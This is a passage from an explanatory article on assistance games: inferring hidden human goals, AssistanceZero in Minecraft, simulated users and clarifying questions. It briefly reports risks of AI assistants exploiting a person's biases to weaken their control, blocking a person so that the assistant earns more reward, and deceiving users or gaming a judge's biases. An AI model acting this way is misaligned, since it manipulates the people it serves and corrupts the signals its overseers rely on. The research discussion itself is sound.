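| Wants soup | 0.9 | 99% | 4% | 2% |
| Wants salad and often makes tea | 0.6 | – | 96% | 49% |
| Wants soup but often heats it without the kettle | 0.6 | – | – | 49% |

When the helper considers only two explanations, the true one is missing, and the helper becomes almost certain of the wrong dish. Another ten evenings like these would raise the odds on soup from 81 to 1 to more than 6,500 to 1. Bayesian updating moves probability toward whichever listed explanation best predicts the behaviour, and that explanation's reward can be far from the true one. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) concludes that even a very mild error in the assumed link between preferences and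 behaviour can cause a very large error in the inferred reward.

Adding the true explanation fixes the problem, but adding a fourth creates a tie that observing more similar evenings cannot break. To break it, the helper would need different evidence, such as seeing what the cook eats, or a reason to think one explanation more likely from the start. The tie is still better than false certainty because the helper can plan for both dishes.

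Longer lists of possible biases also take more data and computation. Shah and colleagues needed thousands of demonstrations, far more than one cook could give. De Peuter and Kaski's adviser used about ten hours of processor time for each simulated trip, or roughly 20 minutes per interaction. Inferring the bias took almost none of that time because it was a single yes-or-no question. Each added bias multiplies the number of combinations to consider, and the exact calculation in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* doesn't scale to open-ended tasks. De Peuter and Kaski also warn that an assistant with an accurate model of somebody's biases could exploit those biases to weaken that person's control.

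In their experiments, the adviser considered a limited sample of reward functions that didn't include the person's exact one. Late in the task, its uncertainty was low but its error remained high. A helper can notice such a gap by checking whether its most probable explanation predicts the person's behaviour well. A cook who wanted soup would fill the kettle on six or fewer evenings out of ten only about one time in 80, so the helper with two explanations has good reason to doubt both.

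De Peuter and Kaski's adviser still did well, which they think is partly because people could ignore its bad suggestions. Real people are less protected in this way, because their biases may also lead them to accept bad advice.

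## Building houses in Minecraft: planning over an enormous set of goals

Most of the assistants discussed so far worked from a list of goals, and the longest list had 661 entries. Listing every possible goal is impractical when the goal is a whole building. Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant to help a player build a house in Minecraft without seeing the plans, using an algorithm called AssistanceZero that doesn't list the possible goals. Their setting has more than 10^400 possible houses.

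The building site is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 locations, each holding one of ten block types, including air. The person sees the finished house as a transparent blueprint. The assistant sees only the site and what the person does, and the two can't talk. At each step, a player can move, place a block, break a block or do nothing. That makes over 20,000 actions if every location and block type is counted separately. Both players gain 1 point for a correct placement or removal and lose 1 point for an incorrect one.

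Some jobs, such as digging the foundation, require little knowledge of the house, while adding the final decorations requires a lot. The houses came from an earlier project in which people built whatever they liked, and the assistant never trained on the test houses.

### A belief made of 11,000 numbers

AssistanceZero stores a probability for each block type at each location, which takes 1,100 × 10 = 11,000 numbers. This is enough to score a single action, because each placement or removal changes only one location. Suppose a location should hold either brick or air, and brick has probability p. Placing a brick there earns on average

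p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

so it is worth doing if p is above one half, whatever the rest of the house looks like.

The simplification loses the connections between locations. Suppose a wall is equally likely to be three or four blocks high, and a fourth row would take 20 blocks. The real house has either all 20 or none, but the stored belief only gives each block a probability of one half. If each block were sampled independently, a complete fourth row would appear about once in a million samples. A planner therefore can't use these probabilities to sample a plausible house, or to calculate a reward that depends on several blocks together, such as a bonus for a finished roof.

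The loss matters less than it might, because a neural network recalculates all 11,000 numbers from the history of the game at every step. When the person lays the first block of a fourth row, the network can raise the probability of the other 19 blocks, because rows in training tended to be complete. The connections between blocks are stored in the network's weights instead of in the belief. The network learns which behaviour goes with which houses from games with a simulated person, instead of applying Bayes' rule to a human model, so the human model affects its inferences only through those games.

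### Searching with predictions

AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at Go and chess by combining a neural network with a tree search, which tries out sequences of moves before choosing one. AlphaZero can search because it knows the rules that determine the next position and the winner. An assistant knows neither the next state, which depends on the person, nor the reward, which depends on the hidden house. AssistanceZero's network therefore has four outputs, called *heads*:

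- the policy head suggests actions for the assistant
- the value head estimates the reward still to come
- the goal head gives the block probabilities
- the human-action head predicts what the person will do next

With the fixed human model, the assistant faces a POMDP, and it searches for a good action as follows.

1. It picks an action to try. It favours actions that have scored well so far, and those that the policy head recommends but the search has rarely tried.
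2. It draws an action for the person from the human-action head's predictions.
3. It works out the new state of the site and estimates the reward from the block probabilities.
4. It repeats these steps until it reaches a situation it hasn't tried before. The network evaluates that situation, and the result updates the score of every action that led there.

The search does this 100 times for each decision in training and 20 times in tests, about as many as an older graphics card can manage at playing speed. The actions it tried most often then become the most likely choices.

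Step 3 has to avoid the mistake from the example with the bowl on the left counter, where a planner averaged the rewards and the cook's movements separately. Suppose the network gives brick a 10% chance at some location, and in the simulation the person lays a brick there. With the old belief, the move would score 2 × 0.1 − 1 = −0.8, as if it were probably a mistake. The search instead scores the move with the network's updated belief after the move. If that belief is 95%, the score is +0.9.

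Because the belief changes during the search, the assistant can in principle choose an action for the information the person's response will reveal, which QMDP can't do. In practice it can't look far ahead, because each step of delay lowers the value of a reward by 5%. A reward 50 steps away counts for only 8% of its full value, and a game can last 1,500 steps.

Training alternates between playing games and adjusting the network to reduce a total error, or *loss*, with five parts:

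- **Policy:** how far the policy head's suggestions are from the choices the search made. Reducing this teaches the network to pick good actions without searching.
- **Value:** the squared difference between the predicted reward and the reward that followed.
- **Goal:** a penalty for giving low probability to the blocks of the true house, which the training program knows.
- **Goal stability:** how far the goal predictions have moved from those the network made when the game took place. This discourages the network from fitting itself to the houses it has seen most recently.
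- **Human action:** a penalty for giving low probability to what the person did.

In a smaller test, removing the stability term cut the assistant's share of the building from 25% to 18%, and removing the network's memory of earlier steps cut it to zero.

### Why ordinary reinforcement learning built almost nothing

Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that makes actions more likely when better rewards follow them. PPO easily learned to build a house that was visible to it, but it learned to build almost nothing when the house was hidden.

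They think the reward was too noisy. Suppose the assistant places a block that is right with probability 0.6. The average reward is +0.2, but each attempt earns either +1 or −1, a spread about five times the average. It would take roughly 100 such placements to be reasonably confident that they help. The signal PPO learns from also includes the person's later successes and mistakes, which the assistant barely influences. Most of the assistant's early placements are wrong, so the easiest thing for PPO to learn is to stop placing blocks. AssistanceZero's search avoids much of this noise by using the estimated average of +0.2 directly.

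The table gives results for 1,000 test games with a simulated person who imitated human players.

| Assistant | House completed | Person's place and break actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO without memory | 72.4% | 200 | 2.2% |
| The same, rewarded only for its own actions | 74.0% | 200 | 3.5% |
| The same, with extra training on choosing the right block type | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
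| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| AssistanceZero without search during the test | 80.2% | 158 | 27.3% |

The two best versions of PPO are no longer trained on the assistance game itself, because they reward the assistant only for the blocks it places. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that such an assistant could gain by keeping the person from building, so that it can place more of the blocks.

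They also gave the best PPO assistant a goal head like AssistanceZero's, and its share of the building fell from 7.2% to 2.8%. Learning to predict the house was evidently not enough, since PPO has no step that uses the prediction to compare actions. The last row of the table shows that the search is needed only in training, because by the end the policy head had learned to make equally good choices without it. AssistanceZero trained on about 8 million steps of play and PPO on about 5 million, so the comparison isn't perfectly even, but PPO had already settled into doing very little.

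### Eight models of the person

These results depend on how the person is simulated, so Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight methods. They recorded five people in 18 games, nine played alone and nine with an experienced player as the assistant.

Two of the models, trained with PPO and AlphaZero, maximise reward and use no human data. The PPO model includes some randomness, which makes it roughly Boltzmann-rational. Three others imitate the recordings, one using the games played alone, one using the games played with help, and one using both. The last three use piKL, which runs a tree search for high reward but starts from one of the imitation models, so it favours actions a person might take.

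The second column of the table measures how badly each model predicted people who were building alone, so lower is better. The other columns show how quickly each model built houses by itself.

| Human model | Prediction error | Built after 5 minutes | After 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 96% | 99% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Imitation, games alone | 2.11 | 13% | 30% | 58% |
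| Imitation, games with help | 2.13 | 18% | 40% | 71% |
| Imitation, all games | 1.89 | 17% | 41% | 71% |
| piKL, games alone | 2.18 | 40% | 66% | 82% |
| piKL, games with help | 2.25 | 42% | 74% | 92% |
| piKL, all games | 1.98 | 44% | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 42% | 80% | 95% |

The error is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what the person did. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, an error of 1.89 corresponds to a typical probability of 15%, and 12.23 to about one in 200,000. Picking at random from all 20,000 actions would have given people's actions a higher probability than the PPO model did.

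The imitation models predict single actions well but build too slowly, probably because small errors accumulate and lead them into situations that the recordings don't cover. The piKL models predict almost as well and build at about human speed, partly because of tuning. A setting controls how closely piKL follows the imitation model. Laidlaw and colleagues chose a value at which the models built 44% of the house in five minutes, while other values gave 36% or 60%.

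They then trained an assistant with each model and tested each assistant with all eight models. The piKL models produced the best assistants, and the two reward-maximising models produced the worst, much as self-play had in Overcooked.

This is a warning for every method that infers goals by assuming people are nearly optimal, because such a method can treat ordinary clumsiness as strong evidence about the goal. Suppose a player takes a slightly roundabout route. A near-optimal model might give that step a probability of 0.001 if the goal is a house with a porch and 0.00001 if the goal is a house without one. Bayes' rule uses only the ratio, so the odds on the porch rise by a factor of 100, even though both probabilities are tiny. A model based on real players might give the step probabilities of 0.15 and 0.10, which would raise the odds by a factor of only 1.5.

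The experiment tested only two reward-maximising models, and a noisier one might have predicted people better. But more noise alone probably wouldn't be enough, because Laidlaw and Dragan found consistent habits in Overcooked players.

### Comparison with autocomplete and imitation

Laidlaw and colleagues also built Minecraft versions of two common ways of training AI assistants. The first, *pretraining*, resembles code completion tools such as GitHub Copilot. The researchers generated 10,000 games with an imitation model, removed the blueprints, and trained a network to predict the builder's next action. The assistant takes the predicted action itself when the network's confidence is high. The second, *supervised fine-tuning*, trains this network further to copy the experienced human assistant in the recordings.

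| Training | House completed | Person's place and break actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Pretraining | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Fine-tuning | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

AssistanceZero had two advantages in this test. It had trained with the same piKL model that played the person, and it could practise for millions of steps, whereas the fine-tuned assistant had only nine games of expert help to copy. Laidlaw and colleagues tried 540 combinations of fine-tuning settings, so poorly chosen settings are unlikely to explain the gap.

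A study with 16 people removed the first advantage. Each participant built one house five times: once for practice, then alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert. The order of the last four builds varied, and participants weren't told which assistant they had. On average, they rated the helpfulness of the fine-tuned assistant 1.7 out of 5, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the expert 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer place and break actions with AssistanceZero than alone.

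Participants were impressed by how the assistant learned from corrections. In one game, it built the walls too high, and when the player broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant broke the others. An assistant that treated the locations as unrelated would have learned about only that one block, so this shows that the network connects locations even though its belief can't store those connections.

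All the participants had a blueprint, so they knew exactly what they wanted. The study doesn't show how well the assistant would help someone who designs the house while building it.

Laidlaw and colleagues did not run a full comparison with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way to train chat assistants, in which people compare a model's responses and the model is trained to produce the kind they prefer. RLHF normally involves a single agent and compares single responses. In Minecraft, a rater would have to compare single actions, more than half of which are movements, and it is hard to say whether a step left is more helpful than a step up. Laidlaw and colleagues used fine-tuning as a substitute, citing evidence that it often comes close to RLHF in language models. Their results therefore don't show that an assistance game beats RLHF.

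### From blocks to chat messages

They nevertheless propose assistance games as a replacement for RLHF in training chat assistants. In their outline, messages are the actions and the conversation so far is the state. The hidden objective is a written task description drawn from a large collection. One language model, possibly trained on real chats, plays a person with that task. Another reads the description and judges at the end whether the assistant completed the task.

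Laidlaw and colleagues expect an assistant rewarded for the whole conversation to have a reason to ask about an unclear request, while RLHF usually rewards a single response. They also expect the assistant to gain less from deception, because fooling the simulated person doesn't fool a judge who knows the task. For programming, the judge could be a set of tests hidden from the simulated person, giving the assistant a reason to look for bugs that person hadn't noticed.

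*Assistance with large language models* had already tried a simpler version in 2022. It fine-tuned GPT-3 on examples of answering clear questions directly and asking about vague ones, which made GPT-3's answers more accurate. The model learned by copying these examples, without practising on a simulated person.

The closest test of the full proposal comes from Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. Their setup matches an assistance game, though they don't call it one. A simulated user has an intent that the assistant can't see, the two exchange up to five messages each, and language models that know the intent score the conversation. The researchers trained copies of a small, 3-billion-parameter model that differed only in the simulated user they practised with. One simulator was a language model told to act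 like a user. Another used the same underlying model but was trained on what real people wrote to chatbots.

They then had 283 people work on a piece of writing with two assistants side by side and choose the better response at each turn.

| Assistant practised with | Score with role-playing user (0–100) | Score with user trained on real chats (0–100) | How often people preferred it to the original |
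|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (original) | 68.5 | 60.9 | – |
| Role-playing user | 88.5 | 72.9 | 50.6% |
| User trained on real chats | 88.7 | 82.5 | 58.1% |

Practice with the role-playing user raised the assistant's score with that user by 20 points but made no detectable difference with real people. In the Minecraft comparison, too, a human model that didn't behave like people produced a worse assistant. Using a larger language model for the role-playing didn't significantly help, and Suh and colleagues suggest that larger models write more fluently but no more like a user. Larger versions of the simulator trained on real chats did produce better assistants.

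The gain was largest in creative writing and absent in mathematics and programming, where the answer depends more on solving the problem than on understanding the user. The study measured which responses people preferred, so it doesn't show whether this training leads assistants to ask more questions or deceive less. Suh and colleagues used different judges for training and for benchmark tests, because an assistant can learn to exploit a particular judge's biases. A judge that knows the task gives the assistant one less reason to deceive, but the assistant can still fool it.

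### Other difficulties with simulated users

Another design choice is how much the simulated user should know. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) trains a model to write the user's side of real conversations, given a short description of what the user wants. Descriptions of the overall goal worked better than complete specifications or no description. In *DiscoverLLM* (2026), the simulated user starts with a broad intent that becomes more specific when the assistant asks about it or produces something suitable. This models people who, unlike the Minecraft players, don't yet have a blueprint.

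The reward is also a design choice. *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026) subtracts a penalty for long conversations and long messages, so a question has to be worth the user's time. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) compares an outside judge with ratings from the simulated user. User ratings could bring back the problem Laidlaw and colleagues wanted to avoid, since an assistant might earn a high rating by misleading the user.

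The noise that made PPO fail in Minecraft is also a problem in conversations. According to *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026), users vary so much that it is hard to train a model to predict future reward. The paper proposes a method that estimates a separate reward for each turn. Ordinary reinforcement learning worked for Suh and colleagues, perhaps because their assistant could already hold a conversation and had to learn from at most five turns at a time, rather than the 1,500 steps in Minecraft.

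None of these training methods requires the assistant to keep explicit probabilities for what the user wants. Ma and colleagues argue that language model agents fail in long conversations because they don't reliably track this uncertainty. Their system, GOOD, tracks it without training. In shopping, household and programming tasks, at least one version of GOOD matched or beat agents that used only the conversation or a summary of it, at a somewhat higher cost per turn.

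### Working out whether to ask

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, go further by planning with such a belief. They say that existing methods for solving assistance games, including AssistanceZero, can't handle goals expressed in language. Their system, REVOIR, uses a language model to propose a few possible intents and weights them by how well they fit the conversation. It then simulates the user's answer to a possible question under each intent, estimates how much the answers would improve its next action, and asks only if the improvement exceeds the penalty for asking.

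The result depends on whether the user can correct a mistake. Suppose an assistant thinks there is a 60% chance that a user means one thing and a 40% chance that they mean another. The right response scores 1, the wrong one scores 0, and asking a question subtracts 0.1.

- If the conversation ends with the response, answering at once is worth 0.6, and asking first is worth 1 − 0.1 = 0.9.
- If the user can correct a wrong response at a cost of 0.15, answering at once is worth 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.85 = 0.94, so it is better not to ask.

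In tests with a small language model, REVOIR was the only method that needed fewer questions and corrections in total when users could correct it. On simulated cooking tasks with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk, it satisfied 56–59% of the preferences when it had examples of other users. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. Ordinary reasoning models generally asked fewer questions when they had more time to think, apparently because they used the time to improve the answer.

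REVOIR looks only one question ahead, and in the cooking tasks it had to ask all its questions before it started work. Its main tests used simulated users, so they do not resolve the problem that Suh and colleagues found with simulated users that role-play.

### Completing only what is predictable

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, train a programming assistant that doesn't infer the goal. They adapt the empowerment method that Myers and colleagues tested in Overcooked. The assistant learns to write the predictable part of a program and stop where the programmer has a real choice to make.

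A language model finds that point in existing code by estimating the probability of each successive piece of text. Suppose the next four pieces have probabilities of 0.95, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.3, and the cut-off is 0.5. The first three together have a probability of 0.81, and adding the fourth lowers it to 0.24, so the training example ends after the third. This requires no ratings or simulated user.

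In a study with 18 programmers, 78% preferred this assistant to a strong alternative. It made 38% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 31% higher rate and later deleted less of what they had accepted.

The pretrained Minecraft assistant followed a similar rule and acted only when it could predict what the player would do. It built 2% of the house. The rule probably works better for programming, because programs contain long stretches of routine text that the programmer would otherwise have to type. In Minecraft, the player's next block is often hard to predict even when the assistant could help elsewhere, for example by digging the foundation while the player works on a wall.
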